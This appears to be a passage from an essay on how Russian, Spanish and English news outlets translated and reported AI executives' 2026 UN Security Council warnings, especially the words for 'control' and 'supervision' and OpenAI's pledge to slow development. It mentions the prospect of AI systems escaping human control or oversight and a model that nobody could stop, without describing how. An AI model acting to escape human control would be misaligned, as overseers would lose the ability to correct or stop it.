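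Swartz (2026), writing for a US trade site in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards*, also put Trump's objection in the headline. Like AFP, he called the meeting an "emergency" session, which exaggerates the urgency because France had timed it to coincide with the General Assembly.

### "Control" in three languages

Russian *контроль* and Spanish *control* come from a French word for checking, and both can mean either having power over something or inspecting it. A Russian *контролёр*, for example, can be someone who checks bus tickets. English "control" can also mean inspection, as in "passport control", but it mainly means power. A translator could therefore make Altman's fear that people would lose the power to direct AI sound like a complaint that nobody was inspecting it.

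The reports use these words in several ways. Two more examples are *Руководители ведущих AI-компаний предупредили ООН о рисках искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Russian-language edition of the Ukrainian agency UNN, and *Las empresas de IA aseguraron ante la ONU* (2026), from the Argentine regional newspaper El Diario de La Pampa.

| Words | Where | Meaning there |
|---|---|---|
| *потери контроля над* ("loss of control over") | Life.ru, headline | Power over AI |
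| *регулированию и контролю* ("regulation and control") | Life.ru, as a quotation | Supervision by states |
| *контролировать работу* ("control the operation") | RIA Novosti | Either |
| *усилить контроль* ("strengthen control") | UNN | Supervision |
| *control humano* ("human control") | Cofán Mazás (EFE) | Power over AI |
| *controles internacionales* ("international controls") | La Razón de México | Rules and checks |
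| *supervisión estatal* ("state supervision") | El Diario de La Pampa | Supervision |

Life.ru most clearly mixes the two meanings of losing control. It warns of losing control over AI in its headline, but explains below that AI may develop faster than states and international organisations can create "mechanisms of control". It then quotes Altman as saying that AI's growing autonomy *will* lead it to outpace the ability of states and international institutions "to regulate and control it". In RIA Novosti's version of what appears to be the same passage, AI systems *may* develop faster than "our institutions", with no mention of regulation. Open Magazine similarly reports in English that AI could outpace institutions. Life.ru, or whatever source it used, most likely turned a possibility into a prediction and added the regulation.

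The addition changes what would solve the problem. If people are losing control because governments supervise too little, more supervision should fix it. But inspection alone would not meet Altman's condition for training, because a laboratory inspected every day might still train a model that nobody could stop.

RIA Novosti's ambiguous phrase is less serious. It reports Altman as saying that developers must *контролировать* the work of AI systems, which could mean commanding them or just monitoring them. Its direct quotation about keeping models "under human control" makes the stronger meaning likely. The bigger problem is that RIA assigns control only to developers. It omits Altman's line about governments accountable to the people, so a reader could reasonably conclude that he wanted the companies to supervise themselves.

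Russian writers can avoid the confusion. Antipov uses *контроль* for the human control that models might escape, and *надзор*, the usual word for official supervision, for the human oversight that safeguards should preserve. Prepositions also help somewhat, since *контроль над* suggests power over a thing and *контроль за* suggests keeping watch on it. RAPSI uses *контроль за* in its account of Repkin's statement, although the controls he listed cover both meanings.

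Spanish-language writers often used the plural *controles* for rules and checks, to distinguish them from *el control* that people might lose. La Nación wrote that Altman, Amodei and Bengio demanded *controles*, and La Razón de México's *ONU aborda los riesgos globales por auge de IA* (2026) used the plural in its summary too. Neither use is likely to confuse a Spanish-speaking reader.

The EFE dispatch is confusing because of a different word, *supervisión*. In Cofán Mazás's headline, Altman demands *supervisión democrática*, but the body of the article doesn't explain the phrase or mention democratic decisions. It uses *supervisión* only for the human supervision that the technology might escape. The headline is fair to Altman's speech, but a reader of the whole article would probably take "democratic oversight" to mean that humans in general should stay in charge of the machines, which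 an unelected company could arrange by itself.

English-language outlets also mixed the meanings of "control", so translation added to the confusion in Life.ru's report but did not create it. In the Associated Press headline, the leaders ask the UN to "control" AI, meaning regulate it. A few lines later, Altman fears losing "control of the future", meaning the power to decide it. Open Magazine wrote that autonomous systems could "escape effective human oversight", but Altman's reported words were about decisions people could no longer "understand or control".

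### Two other changes in translation

Altman spoke of losing control of the future, while Life.ru, Luis A. and Espinoza all wrote of people losing control of AI itself. Losing control of AI is easier to picture, especially after the break-in at Hugging Face, but it leaves out the danger from obedient systems. Página 12 kept the future in its headline. It used *frente a*, roughly "in the face of", which is a reasonable choice because Spanish has no neat equivalent of losing something *to* someone.

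RIA Novosti's translation of Altman's condition for training is weaker than the English. In its version, developers should not train models without *веских оснований полагать*, "solid grounds to believe", that they can keep the models under human control. Stanciuc and EconoTimes both use the word "case". Other people can examine and reject a case, but a developer can have solid grounds to believe something without showing them to anyone. However, RIA presents the condition as a direct quotation about training, which is further evidence that Altman meant training and not only release.

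### What became of the pledge

Only ABC News and Stanciuc reported Altman's promise that OpenAI would slow down. Stanciuc's headline, that OpenAI "will slow down", sounds like an announced decision, although Altman's pledge had no date. The line below it partly corrects this by adding that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so *again*. The headline happened to be closer to the facts than Stanciuc could have known, because OpenAI's September pause was under way but not yet public.

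Stanciuc quotes the pledge accurately and reports the condition for training straight after it, so a reader could easily conclude that Altman told the Council OpenAI would slow down whenever it lacked a strong case for control. Altman never connected the two, and Stanciuc does not point this out.

ABC News added a condition, reporting that the companies would slow the release of new models "if they recognize a threat". This still leaves the companies to decide what counts as a threat. Altman, as quoted, mentioned neither release nor a threat. Amodei did mention release, promising to slow down as much as necessary to make sure that every technology "that we release is actually safe". ABC probably merged the two promises, which would explain why its account of Altman's commitment is weaker on this point than other outlets' accounts.

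ABC also includes a sentence from Altman that the other eight reports lack. Just before the pledge, he said OpenAI did not believe it was "locked in a race where we are unable to do that". This makes the promise more demanding than it looks in Stanciuc's shorter account, because OpenAI has told the Security Council it is free to slow down and can't easily blame its competitors later if it doesn't.

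ABC compared Altman's pledge with the companies' recent releases, but neither ABC nor Stanciuc asked who would check whether OpenAI had slowed down. Antipov left out the pledge but gave his readers the main reason to doubt it. Discussing Anthropic's earlier proposal for an international way to slow AI development, he wrote that a one-sided pause changes little while competitors keep racing.
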